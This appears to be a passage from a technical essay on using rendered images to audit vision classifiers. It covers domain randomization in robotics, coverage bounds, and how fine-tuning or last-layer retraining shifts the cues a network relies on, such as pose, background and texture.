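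The comparison is less one-sided than the averages suggest. On four of the tasks, which involved picking up an object from a table, the real test added clutter. The generated videos contained clutter but the baseline's randomized renders did not, and omitting clutter had quadrupled the error in the 2017 ablation. With clutter, the three policies averaged 20%, about 33% and about 68% success on those four tasks. Without it, they averaged 48%, 70% and 80%. The last two figures correspond to 28 and 32 successes in 40 attempts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

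The result for opening a fridge and a drawer is harder to explain away. The policy trained on generated video succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, while both baselines failed every time. Huang and colleagues point out that a handle often has the same surface as its door or drawer, so the policy must notice fine detail. Variety mattered as well as realism. With half the simulated movements, the policy never succeeded at these tasks when it had one generated video per movement, but it succeeded 65% of the time when it had two. Randomized renders can still work for handles, since the door-opening humanoid found handles on real doors after training on a large library of realistic materials.

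The video generator had trained on about 130,000 clips of real robots. About 60,000 of them came from DROID, a dataset whose camera arrangement the team copied for most of its tests. The policy needed no real images from the test site, but many real images shaped its training data. Generated video is therefore closer to domain adaptation, because it makes the renderer's output look more like photographs, and its success is not evidence that randomization alone could do the same.

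### Why the studies rank the settings differently

| Test | What helped most | What the training already had right | Where the comparison took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms at a table | Table height, then camera position | Little | Real robot |
| Humanoid walking to an object | Lighting | Scans of the real rooms, a matched camera | Simulation |
| Humanoid opening doors | Realistic materials and lighting together | Varied door shapes, slightly varied camera | Probably simulation |
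| Arms at a table, a fridge and a drawer | Realistic, varied scenes | Varied table height, object size and camera position | Real robot |

Differences in the precision each task requires explain part of the disagreement. Pressing a bell requires accuracy of about a centimetre, so a small error in the assumed camera position can make the robot miss. A robot walking to a chair gets new images as it moves and can correct its course, so lighting that hides the chair matters much more than a slightly misplaced camera.

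How much randomization helps also depends on what the policy can already handle. Huang and colleagues' plain simulator pictures already varied table height, object size, robot position and the outside camera. Those are close to the changes that helped Jin and colleagues most, yet a policy trained with all of them still succeeded only 10% of the time. With the geometry covered, appearance became the main obstacle. Conversely, a policy that misses the bell on an empty table has little to gain from practising with clutter, which may be why clutter added only one point in the large study.

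The results of a simulated test also depend on its designer's choices. Lighting randomization will look essential if the test perturbs the lighting strongly and optional if it perturbs the lighting mildly. A physical robot faces whatever disturbances the room contains, including unintended measurement errors. Studies also randomize over different ranges. Jin and colleagues displaced the virtual camera by up to 1 cm, while the 2017 detectors were trained with cameras anywhere in a box measuring 10 by 5 by 10 cm. A finding that "camera randomization helps" means little without its range, as does an analysis of variance without the ranges of the lamps.

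### What the theory assumes

Roboticists often explain randomization by coverage, an aim that Jin and colleagues state formally. The randomized renders should cover the distribution of real pictures, so that the renderer could produce any picture a real camera might take, but they need not match that distribution.

Coverage alone guarantees less than it seems to. Let p_real(x) be the probability density of a picture x in reality and p_DR(x) its density among the randomized renders, and suppose that the right answer for a given picture is the same in both. If there is a number C such that p_real(x) ≤ C·p_DR(x) for every picture, then the average loss in reality obeys

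$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{real}}[\,l\,] = \int l(x)\,p_{\mathrm{real}}(x)\,dx \;\le\; C\int l(x)\,p_{\mathrm{DR}}(x)\,dx = C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{DR}}[\,l\,].$$

C grows as realistic pictures become rarer among the renders. If C is 500, a network that errs on 0.1% of renders may still err on 50% of real pictures, because its few errors could all fall on realistic renders. Wider randomization makes it more likely that some C exists, but it also spreads the renders more thinly, which can make C larger.

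The first detectors did not strictly satisfy coverage, since no combination of checker patterns produces a photograph of a laboratory table. They still worked, most likely because the network learned features, such as outlines, that are nearly the same for a checkered cone and a wooden one. Coverage would then hold approximately for the features, though not for the images themselves. The inequality does not specify when a network will learn such features.

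The best-known theorem concerns movement rather than vision. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models the simulator as a set of possible worlds that differ in physical parameters such as friction. The real world is one of them, but the robot doesn't know which. Randomized training finds the policy with the best average reward over the set, and the theorem bounds how far this policy falls short of the best policy for the real world over a task of H steps.

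When the set is finite, the shortfall grows no faster than roughly the square root of H. If it were exactly √H, the robot would lose 10 units of reward in 100 steps and 100 units in 10,000 steps, so the loss per step would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The policy limits the shortfall by using its memory of how objects slide and respond to infer which world it is in and adjust its actions. The proof therefore requires that the policy remember earlier steps and that the robot be able to get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time, so that it can recover from early mistakes.

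Little of this applies to a classifier that labels single images. It has no earlier steps to remember and no later ones in which to recover, so H is 1, and a bound that improves with task length gives no useful guarantee. The assumption that the simulated set includes the real environment is also much easier to accept for a friction coefficient, a single number, than for the appearance of a room.

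### The audit runs in the opposite direction

A stress test swaps the roles of photographs and renders while keeping the classifier's weights fixed. The coverage inequality still holds, but now the photographs have to cover the renders, which means that pictures similar to each render the tester draws must have been reasonably common among the classifier's training photographs.

Randomizing textures more widely makes a robot's training set cover more of reality, but it moves a test set further outside the range of the photographs, as the animal skins did in Leclerc and colleagues' test. An audit of pose therefore needs renders in which only the pose falls outside that range, while lighting, surfaces and backgrounds vary within it.

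The robots' success rates also don't show that randomization would remove the rendering shift for an auditor's classifier. When a door-opening policy improved from 5% to 81%, training on varied images changed its weights. Showing a fixed classifier the same variety only measures how much its answers depend on the settings being varied.

The ranking of settings doesn't transfer to classifiers either. A centimetre's error in camera position ruins a bell press because the arm must reach a point in space, but it barely alters a picture of a chair and doesn't change its label. Lighting and surfaces are more plausible causes of trouble for a classifier, but the networks that proved so sensitive to them had trained on grey objects or under fixed lamps, while a classifier trained on a million photographs has had examples with widely varied lighting. The small gap Ibrahim and colleagues found for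 lighting colour is more direct evidence of how lighting affects classifiers than any result from a robot.

Some of the evidence does carry over, including the errors that remained after randomization. Detectors trained on thousands of random textures still made errors about three times larger on real images than on renders, and the car detectors performed well below those trained on street photographs. If a network trained on varied renders is still sensitive to the difference between renders and photographs, a tester should not assume that averaging over varied renders removes the effect of that difference on a network whose weights are fixed. The photograph-trained classifier might be less sensitive, but that has to be measured.

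Classification accuracy is a coarse measure, like a count of successful grasps. It can hide a loss of margin like that of the upright rendered chair, just as a grasp count can hide a position error measured in centimetres. This is another reason to compare margins on matched photographs and renders.

Improving the pictures themselves should also help, because the network doesn't have to learn anything. Better lighting and surfaces bring a render closer to the classifier's training images, whichever direction the transfer runs. An auditor could also run renders through an image or video generator that preserves their depth, as Huang and colleagues did. But their generator was trained on real robot scenes, and one trained on few upturned chairs might draw them badly, so the auditor would have to check that people still recognize the object.

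Ordinary-value adaptation is the closest match to the robotics work, because the auditor trains on renders. The robotics results suggest keeping only the pose at its ordinary value and varying the lights, materials and backgrounds from render to render. The variety need not be enormous, since on the door tasks using a tenth of the material library came within 3 to 8 points of using all of it. But varied textures teach a network to stop using texture, which the photograph-trained model may have depended on, so the training method that removes the most rendering shift may also change the model most.

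## Whether training on renders changes the cues a model uses

A stress test should describe the classifier that people use, but ordinary-value adaptation produces a different classifier, and any gap measured afterwards belongs to the adapted one. For example, Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 was most likely to recognize a rendered mug when it held coffee. Suppose a tester adapts the network to renders of empty mugs, then fills the mugs and tests again. The adapted network has learned to recognize mugs without coffee, probably by their shape, so adding coffee may now make little difference. The tester would report that the network does not rely on coffee, while the original network, still in use, would keep labelling empty mugs as buckets.

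In that example, adaptation removes a cue. It could also add one, if something in the renders happens to predict the label, or change the weight of cues the network already used. The measured gap could therefore be too small or too large. Accuracy on ordinary renders would not reveal the error, because two networks can reach the same accuracy through different cues.

### Varied properties and constant properties

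Randomizing a property during training teaches a model to ignore it. Holding a property constant teaches the model nothing about it, and so gives it no reason to cope when the property changes. A made-up final layer shows the difference. Let its score for "chair" be

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{backrest} + w \times \text{grass} + c,$$

where backrest is 1 if the picture shows a backrest, grass is 1 if the background is grass, and training chooses w and c. If the backgrounds vary at random for every class, training pushes w towards 0, for the same reason that randomized light stops a network from using light to tell chairs from stools.

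If every training render has a grass background, a layer with w = 0 and c = 0 gives each chair a score of 2, and so does a layer with w = 3 and c = −3. Both layers therefore fit the training renders equally well. On a water background, the layer with w = 0 still gives the chair a score of 2, but the layer with w = 3 gives it −1.

Mozifian and colleagues state a formal version of this for robots. They assume that a robot's reward is a linear function of variables describing the scene, plus Gaussian noise. If the training data include a deliberate change to each variable, the data identify which variables cause the reward. Ordinary-value adaptation deliberately leaves out changes to pose, so the network cannot learn from the renders whether being upright is part of being a chair.

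Varying the lights and materials while fixing only the pose, as the robotics results suggest, would make the network depend less on surfaces, but its dependence on pose could still change.

### Robot arms trained with and without randomization

Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) make the most direct comparison in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They trained networks by trial and error in simulation to move a robot arm to a red ball, using one small colour image at each step. Some agents also received readings from the arm's joints. For half the agents, the team randomized the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every step, but it never randomized the lighting or camera position.

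The table gives success rates for the Jaco arm with joint sensing, over 250 target positions.

| Test | Trained without randomization | Trained with randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's plain visuals | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| Blue ball added | 0.914 | 0.991 |
| Yellow ball added | 0.451 | 0.987 |
| Red cube added | 0.258 | 0.970 |
| Reflective ground | 0.618 | 0.946 |
| Dim light | 0.587 | 0.442 |
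| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| Arm made invisible | 0.001 | 0.916 |

Agents trained with and without randomization are indistinguishable on the plain visuals, but they find the ball and the arm in different ways. The agent trained without randomization seems to head for anything with a lot of red. Yellow objects mislead it because screens make yellow from red and green, while blue objects mostly don't. With randomized surfaces, red patches can appear anywhere in the scene, so colour alone becomes a poor guide and shape becomes useful.

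The invisible-arm test suggests that randomization changed which cue the agent used. Without randomization, the agent located its arm in the image even though it had clean joint readings. Randomization constantly changed the arm's appearance while the joint readings stayed reliable, so the agent learned to manage with the readings alone. Dai and colleagues caution that the unrandomized agent's performance may have collapsed partly because images with an invisible arm were unfamiliar to it.

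The same method had no such effect on the other robot, a Fetch arm, whose randomized agent succeeded only 2.3% of the time when its arm was invisible. The Jaco agent's protection against the red cube also depended on where the cube stood. With the cube at nine different positions, the best randomized Jaco agent succeeded 46% of the time, against 20% for the best unrandomized one. The paper treats the small spread across the nine positions as a sign that location hardly matters, but 46% is far below the 97% in the main test. Randomization apparently reduced the effect of red objects on the agent without eliminating it.

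Training on varied renders also created a new weakness. Jaco agents without joint sensing succeeded almost every time on randomized visuals but averaged 0.650 on the simulator's plain ones, although plain surfaces should have been an easy special case. The drop remained when the random look was chosen once per attempt instead of at every step. An adapted classifier could likewise get used to varied training renders and do worse on simpler ones. In the dim-light row, the randomized agent also did worse than the other agent under a change that its training had not included.

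A heatmap of the image regions that affect a network's output can miss such changes. Dai and colleagues made these maps by covering one small region at a time. For the unrandomized Jaco agents, the map showed a strong response to the red cube when the agent had no joint sensing and very little when it did, yet both agents lost more than 70 points when the cube appeared.

All these agents started from random weights, so the experiment shows which cues agents learn from scratch. It can't show how quickly a few thousand steps of adaptation would displace cues that a network had already learned from a million photographs. The best evidence on renders for that question comes from pretrained classifiers.

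### When only some of the renders vary

In one version of their test, Ibrahim and colleagues gave a chosen share of the training objects unusual values of a factor such as position or lighting colour, while the rest kept their ordinary values. Varying 5% of the objects widened the position gap from about −5 points to nearly −40, and the lighting colour gap from about −2 to nearly −40.

The table averages the paper's linear evaluation scores for its 11 models. Each figure is accuracy on new objects when the factor varies in the test.

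| Share of training objects that varied | None | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 66.5% | 40.8% | 65.0% | 68.2% |
| Lighting colour | 70.2% | 41.6% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Pose | 30.2% | 32.7% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

The pretrained networks handled changes of position and light colour well, but training only a new final layer on slightly varied renders lowered their accuracy under these changes by over 25 points. Accuracy on varied poses, which the pretrained networks handled much less well, rose a little. Full fine-tuning gave the same pattern at 5%, with accuracy on varied positions falling from 76.4% to 45.3%.

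Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting. When 5% of the 50 objects in each class vary in position, two or three objects supply all of that class's off-centre images. Since position took 101 values, those few objects may also have supplied most of the training images. A network can memorize these objects and then treat an off-centre position as a cue that one of them is present. New objects in off-centre positions would mislead the network.

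Varying a large share of the objects mostly undid the harm, although the narrower accuracy gap overstates the improvement. Under linear evaluation, accuracy at the ordinary position fell from 76.8% when 5% of objects varied to 64.4% when 95% did, and this drop accounts for part of the narrowing.

Varying whole classes did more harm. The team chose 27 of the 54 classes at random, varied one factor for half the objects in those classes, fully fine-tuned the models and tested them on all the classes. The gap averaged −50 points and was −60 for pose. The paper compares this with a gap of about −20 for training with no variation, but the caption of its results describes the figures as differences between the varied and unvaried classes, so the two numbers may not measure quite the same thing. Classes very similar in word meaning to a varied one did better, and most others did about equally badly.

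A shortcut would explain this. If only 27 classes ever appear tilted during training, a model can learn that a tilted object belongs to one of those 27, and then mislabel tilted objects from other classes. The paper doesn't report which wrong labels the models gave, which would have tested this explanation. Whatever the explanation, an adaptation set assembled from mixed sources, with odd angles for only some classes, could introduce a dependence on pose that the photograph-trained network didn't have.

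When half the objects varied in one factor, the gaps for the other factors also narrowed, by 1 to 3 points on average. The effect was largest between position and lighting colour, and the gap for pose narrowed least. This is mildly encouraging for a tester who wants to randomize the lights and leave pose alone, since varying the light seems to change the measured effect of pose only slightly.

### A correction that raised other sensitivities

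In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) audited networks with known flaws, corrected them with extra training and audited them again. This small, single-author study uses toy images, but it is unusual in measuring sensitivity to every factor before and after the correction. The audit is an analysis of variance on the network's loss, one factor at a time. The F ratio divides the variation between groups of images with different values of the factor by the variation within the groups, and it is near 1 when the factor has no effect on the loss.

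The first set of images shows simple shapes that differ in size, orientation and position, and the task is to name the shape. Sarkar built two flaws into the 30,000 training images. Horizontal position predicted the shape perfectly, and the shapes appeared at only a few of the 40 orientations. The audit used 5,000 images without these flaws. To correct the network, Sarkar fine-tuned it on 2,000 images at more varied orientations and on 500 pairs of images that were identical except for horizontal position. A penalty added to the usual loss increased with the distance between the network's internal features for the two images in a pair.

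| Factor | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position (planted shortcut) | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Orientation (planted coverage failure) | 45.9 | 20.3 |
| Size | 5.8 | 26.3 |
| Vertical position | 1.5 | 1.5 |

By this measure, the position shortcut disappeared and sensitivity to size increased. Accuracy on a separate balanced test rose from 49.9% to 75.1%. Training on the same images without the penalty gave 79.0%, and training on the same number of images drawn at random from the balanced collection gave 82.4% to 85.1%.

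An F of 2.1 is surprisingly small for a shortcut that predicted the label perfectly. It is probably small because the audit examines one factor at a time. For example, a hypothetical network could use only position and output "square" on the left, "ellipse" in the centre and "heart" on the right.

| Accuracy | Left | Centre | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
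| Ellipse | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Heart | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Position determines every answer, but average accuracy is the same at every position, so a one-factor analysis would find no effect of position. The whole effect lies in the interaction between shape and position, which was labelled "left over" in the analysis of variance on classifiers A and B. Sarkar acknowledges that factors which interact may need a larger analysis. A fall from 2.1 to 1.0 is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut has gone, because the test could barely detect it to begin with.

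The second experiment trained a network to outline objects in drawn scenes, using 500 training scenes that varied only in the material of the objects. After correction, the network's F fell from 89.8 to 9.8 for background complexity and from 5.8 to 1.8 for light direction, but rose from 2.2 to 134.5 for camera angle and from 10.3 to 97.6 for light intensity. Sarkar calls this "sensitivity transfer" and suggests that when the penalty suppresses one irrelevant property, the network uses the freed capacity to represent another.

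The F of 134.5 doesn't show that camera angle now causes many errors. The corrected network's outlines overlapped the true ones with a score of 0.998 out of 1, up from 0.948. F is the ratio of an effect to the variation within groups, so it can rise sharply when that variation shrinks. For example, using invented numbers, a camera effect of 2.2 and a within-group variation of 1 give an F of 2.2. If correction cut the effect to 1.345 and the variation to 0.01, F would be 134.5, although the camera now mattered less. The paper's table gives just one set of values after correction, apparently for the run with the penalty, so we can't tell whether ordinary fine-tuning would have produced the same rise. The experiment does show that correcting one dependence changed the pattern of the others.

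In a third experiment, Sarkar altered a program that draws coloured shapes so that changing the drawing style also changed the shape's size. The F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and the F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. A renderer can link settings in the same way, for example when a new background also changes the light on the object.

The paper also claims that eight test runs are enough for five factors with two values each, while keeping the effect of each single factor "unconfounded". That's true only if the factors don't interact. Write the two values of each factor as −1 and +1. Eight runs can cover every combination of three factors, say light, background and texture. Pose must then follow a rule based on them, for example

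$$\text{pose} = \text{light} \times \text{background}.$$

The chair is upturned exactly when light and background have the same sign, so a tester cannot distinguish an effect of pose from a joint effect of light and background in the eight runs. Statisticians call such a plan resolution III. The paper describes its plan as resolution IV, which would separate single-factor effects from two-factor ones, but a standard plan of this type needs 16 runs to do that for five factors. The error does not affect the reported audits, because they used 5,000 and 400 images. But a tester who used the eight-run plan could mistake a failure like classifier B's, which needs two conditions at once, for reliance on pose.

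### Why full fine-tuning distorts the features

Full fine-tuning can also change a network's features unevenly, and Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out how. A tiny invented case follows their argument. Let an image consist of two numbers: a, which upright renders show, and b, which is 0 in every upright render and appears only when an object is upturned. The correct score is 2a + 2b. The network computes

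$$\text{score} = v\,(p\,a + q\,b),$$

where p and q come from the pretrained layers and both equal 1, and v is the new final layer, which starts at 1. The pretrained feature a + b is exactly what the task needs.

Linear evaluation keeps p and q fixed and raises v to 2. The score becomes 2a + 2b, which is right for both upright and upturned objects. Full fine-tuning adjusts all three numbers. Each update to q is proportional to b, which is always 0 in training, so q stays at 1. v and p rise together until their product is 2, when both are about 1.41. The score is then 2a + 1.41b, which is right on every upright render but about 29% too low on whatever b contributes, because training on upright objects distorted a feature that had been fine for upturned ones.

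If the tester runs linear evaluation first, v is already 2, so no error remains and fine-tuning changes nothing. That suggests training the final layer first and then all the weights. Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten pairs of datasets, each with a training set and a shifted test set. Two of the shifted sets were designed to closely replicate the training images. The figures are average accuracies.

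| Procedure | Images like the training images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear evaluation | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear evaluation, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

One of the ten resembles adaptation to renders. The team trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. On the test images, full fine-tuning scored 55.5%, linear evaluation scored 79.7% and the two-step procedure scored 80.7%. Stopping the fine-tuning early didn't close the overall gap, even when the team used the shifted images to choose the stopping point and learning rate.

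On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of images like the training images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The two-step procedure moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009, roughly 20 times less.

Linear evaluation had no advantage over full fine-tuning when the shifted images closely resembled the training ones, or when the pretrained features were poor. The proof applies to two-layer linear networks, and the results on rendered images don't fully match it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment, full fine-tuning slightly raised average accuracy on varied poses even as the pose gap widened. Still, distortion of the pretrained features could account for some of that gap, as could the forgetting that Lee and colleagues analysed.

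### Frozen features and a new final layer

Freezing the features prevents this distortion, but a new final layer can still change which cues decide the answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) demonstrates this on datasets including Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a model can use it as a shortcut. The four combinations of bird type and background form four groups. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had an average accuracy of 98.1%, weighted by each group's share of the training set, but only 74.9% on the worst group.

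Kirichenko and colleagues then froze the network, discarded its final layer and trained a new one on a small set in which the four combinations were equally common. The worst-group score rose to 92.9%, and the average fell to 94.2%. The frozen features already carried good information about the bird. Even a network trained only on pictures with matching backgrounds, which scored 38.4% on the worst group, scored 94% when the same birds were shown on a plain grey background.

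They found that the network's class scores on these images were close to the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the background alone. For example, a waterbird on land might have a bird score of +2 and a background score of −3. With equal weights the total is −1, and the network predicts "landbird". If a new final layer cuts the weight on the background to 0.2, the total is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the network correctly predicts "waterbird" from the same frozen features.

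The same procedure made a network trained on ImageNet rely more on shape and less on texture. The usual test uses pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and "shape bias" is the share of answers that follow the shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. Retraining only its final layer on pictures whose original textures had been painted over raised this to 34.0% but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Retraining the layer on a mixture of painted and ordinary pictures gave a shape bias of 30.6% and an accuracy of 74.5%. Training a whole network on painted pictures gave a shape bias of 81.4%, so the final layer controls only part of the preference.

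Fine-tuning could also undo a shape bias. A network trained on a mixture of painted and ordinary pictures had a shape bias of 34.7%. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, a network of this kind had a shape bias of 20.5%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50.

These percentages depend on the test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured the texture preference of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as 0.77 on the usual cue-conflict images and 0.49 on the paper's own dataset. The rise from 21.4% to 34.0% is more reliable than either number alone, because both come from the same test. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a network whose answers follow texture may still encode shape in its intermediate layers. Retraining the final layer can make the network use that information.

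Linear evaluation on renders is last-layer retraining with renders as the training set. If the renders vary in texture, the new layer may rely more on shape than the original layer did, and an audit would then understate the original network's reliance on texture. If every object stands on the same lawn, the new layer can't learn to associate backgrounds with classes, but the original layer's background weights are also gone. This is another reason the background gap need not match the original classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

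Kirichenko and colleagues deliberately chose retraining data that broke the shortcut. Renders have no such design unless the tester builds it in, so it is unknown how far ordinary upright renders would shift the cues a final layer uses. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. This limitation could help an auditor, because a new final layer may leave some of the original network's shortcuts in place to be found. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests separately how easily a shortcut classifier can be fitted to fixed features and what a network learns when all of it is trained.

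### Limiting the change

The argument for adaptation is that a tester can keep the change small. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its final layer, so a new layer for 54 categories has about 111,000 weights, under 1% of the network. Training only this layer, known as linear evaluation, leaves the rest of the network the same as in the model people use. If the features lack some information about an upturned chair, the new layer can't supply it. A tester who needs higher accuracy on ordinary renders can then fine-tune the network, starting from the trained layer. In Kumar and colleagues' measurements, this changed the features far less than fine-tuning without training the layer first.

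However, the cues a model uses can change substantially even when few of its weights change. When only the final layer changed, the Waterbirds network gained 18 points on its worst group, and the classifiers in the partial-variation test lost 25 points on varied positions.

Evidence that fine-tuning often leaves old cues in place supports the defence better. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studied a transformer that reads chest X-rays and traced a shortcut to one attention head, a component that selects which parts of an image to draw on. The head responded to annotations in the corners of the scans on 61.5% of the images before fine-tuning and 62.5% after full fine-tuning. Of the 123 images originally affected, 121 were still affected. Updating only the last two layers and the output layer left 122 affected, but this result is less informative because the head is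 in layer 8 and its weights were presumably frozen.

According to the paper, the annotations survived because they still predicted the diagnosis in the fine-tuning data. Renders may not preserve the shortcuts found in photographs. A fine-tuned network is likely to keep using water as a cue for boats if the rendered boats are also on water, but the cue stops being useful if they are on lawns. Adaptation is therefore most likely to preserve the cues under audit when the ordinary renders reproduce the associations found in photographs, though such renders also teach the network those associations again.

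A tester can also check for changed cues on photographs, where rendering plays no part. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes a suitable test. It damages one property at a time, by shuffling patches of the image to destroy shape, smoothing surfaces to remove texture or converting to grey to remove colour, and measures how much accuracy falls. In its comparisons, fine-tuned networks depended less on colour and texture than counterparts without fine-tuning, though the differences varied with the type of image.

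Testing the original and the adapted classifier on photographs with the same three changes would show whether adaptation had altered how much the classifier relies on shape, texture and colour. Testing both on photographs with swapped backgrounds would show whether their reliance on the background differed. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a classifier adapted to ordinary renders. It would need only the photographs that most testers already have, and no unusual poses or new 3D models would be required.

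## Whether the remaining drop shows reliance on the factor

If a network still does much worse on upturned chairs after a tester has randomized the lamps and adapted the network to upright renders, the remaining drop is evidence that the network relies on pose. The drop's apparent size depends on the scale used to measure it, and the drop doesn't show why the network fails or whether the original classifier relies on pose as much as the adapted one.

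### Points, shares and log-odds

Besides percentage points, a tester can express a drop as the share of accuracy kept, which is the accuracy at the unusual values divided by the accuracy at the ordinary value. Another option is log-odds, which convert an accuracy a into

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

This is 0 for an accuracy of 50%, about 1 for 73% and about 2 for 88%. The table applies all three scales to the averages that Ibrahim and colleagues report for their 11 adapted models.

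| | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, linear evaluation | 42.0 | 42% | 1.79 |
| Pose, full fine-tuning | 50.0 | 40% | 2.29 |
| Background, linear evaluation | 26.2 | 64% | 1.11 |
| Background, full fine-tuning | 22.1 | 73% | 1.13 |

The drop from pose is large on every scale. Fine-tuning makes it look clearly larger in points and log-odds, but hardly larger as a share. Fine-tuning shrinks the drop from background in points and as a share, but leaves it almost unchanged in log-odds.

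The share suits a pose that spoils a fixed fraction of the pictures the network would otherwise get right. Log-odds suit the margin example, in which turning the chair over reduces the margin by a fixed amount. Suppose the margins in a test set follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, with average μ and width s. The accuracy is then 1/(1 + e^(−μ/s)), and its log-odds are μ/s. Reducing every margin by p lowers the log-odds by p/s, whether the network started at 60% or at 90%. Points don't correspond to a similar model of errors, but they count the extra errors per hundred pictures, which is what someone deploying the network cares about.

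The log-odds in the table are calculated from average accuracies. Calculating them for each model and then averaging gives 1.91 and 2.31 for pose, and 1.22 and 1.14 for background. Without MAE, the network pretrained to fill in hidden patches, the background figures are 1.26 and 1.06, so fine-tuning reduced the effect of background for most models.

### When accuracy has no room to fall

MAE is either the most robust of the 11 models or nearly the least, depending on the scale. Its accuracy under linear evaluation was only 21.1% on ordinary renders and 7.3% when the pose varied, while random guessing among the 54 categories would score 1.9%. Its drop of 13.8 points was the smallest of any model, as was its fall in log-odds, at 1.22. But it kept only 35% of its accuracy, the second-lowest share.

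Full fine-tuning suggests that the small drop was a floor effect, meaning that accuracy started too close to its minimum to fall much. The fine-tuned MAE lost 50.5 points when the pose varied, close to the average for all models. This comparison is not conclusive, because fine-tuning may also have increased the model's reliance on upright poses. Changing the scale can't fix the linear result, because the network got about four in five upright objects wrong. Turning over an object that it already mislabels shows almost nothing about its reliance on pose.

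### Telling a coverage failure from a shortcut

A drop caused by pose may come from a coverage failure, which calls for training pictures of upturned chairs, or from a shortcut, which calls for pictures that break the misleading association. Changing the suspected cue while keeping the pose ordinary can help tell the two apart.

Suppose the tester suspects that the network recognizes chairs partly by the floor and the shadow beneath the legs. Turning a chair over in mid-air removes both, so a failure could come from the pose or from the missing floor and shadow. The table gives invented accuracies for two networks.

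| | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| Upright, floor and shadow present | 80% | 80% |
| Upright, floor and shadow removed | 78% | 45% |
| Upturned, floor and shadow present | 32% | 65% |
| Upturned, floor and shadow removed | 30% | 30% |

Comparing only the first and last rows would show the same 50-point drop for both networks. Network C loses 48 points from the pose and 2 from the missing floor, which suggests a coverage failure. Network D loses 35 points from the missing floor even when the chair is upright, so it relies on the floor as a shortcut. The coverage diagnosis is less certain, because Network C might use a cue that the tester didn't think to remove.

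Abbas and Deny ran a test of this kind by keeping each object upright and rotating only the background, filling the corners of the picture with grey. The networks that were weakest on unusual poses lost some accuracy, while the strongest were unaffected. The grey corners may have contributed to the loss, but replacing the background with plain grey also lowered most networks' accuracy on the unusual poses and raised that of the best ones. The weaker networks therefore seem to use the background as a cue.

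That cue can't explain the networks' failures on unusual poses, though, because it was still present in the main test. The background stayed upright while the object turned, and two of the three backgrounds for each object matched its usual surroundings. Networks trained on very large collections had smaller drops, which also fits a coverage failure, since larger collections probably contain more odd views. But those collections may also contain more photographs that break shortcuts.

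A swap test needs a control for the editing itself. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) cuts objects out of photographs and pastes them onto new backgrounds, taken from pictures of the same class in one set and of a different class in the other. It measures reliance on background as the difference in accuracy between the two sets. Both sets contain cut edges and mismatched light, so the effects of these flaws largely cancel out, and the difference mostly reflects the misleading background.

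*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to image generators used as classifiers, which tend to be biased towards an object's typical colour. To check that the generated test images had not caused this bias, the researchers used the same process to make pictures of objects in unnatural colours. The measured bias disappeared, although any hidden trace of the generator should still have been present. A tester could do the same with renders. If the network fails on boats on lawns but not on boats on water, a flaw common to all the renders can't be the whole explanation.

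Sarkar sorts failures by a fixed rule. If accuracy drops at values that were rare or missing in training, the failure counts as a coverage failure. Otherwise, sensitivity to an irrelevant factor counts as a shortcut. This order is sensible for deciding which training data to add first, but it would label nearly every failure on an upturned chair a coverage failure without testing whether the network relied on a cue. Sarkar's own labels are also questionable. In the drawn-scene experiment, the paper calls the network's sensitivity to background complexity a shortcut, but background complexity never varied during training, so it could not have predicted the right answers.

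### Five versions of the test

The table lists five versions, or arms, of a pose test. For each arm, it gives an informative result, what that result supports, and what else could explain it.

| Arm | Result | What it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | It recognizes upright renders and fails on upturned ones | The network in use fails on these pictures, and rendering alone is not the cause | Rendering and pose may do the damage only together |
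| Randomized test | The gap hardly changes from draw to draw | No single lamp, texture or lens causes the failure | A flaw that all the renders share, such as a crude mesh |
| New final layer | The gap remains | Unfamiliarity with renders in general is not the cause | The new layer may weight cues differently from the original layer |
| Full fine-tuning | The gap remains | The gap survives an adaptation that can also change the features | Training on upright objects may have created part of the gap |
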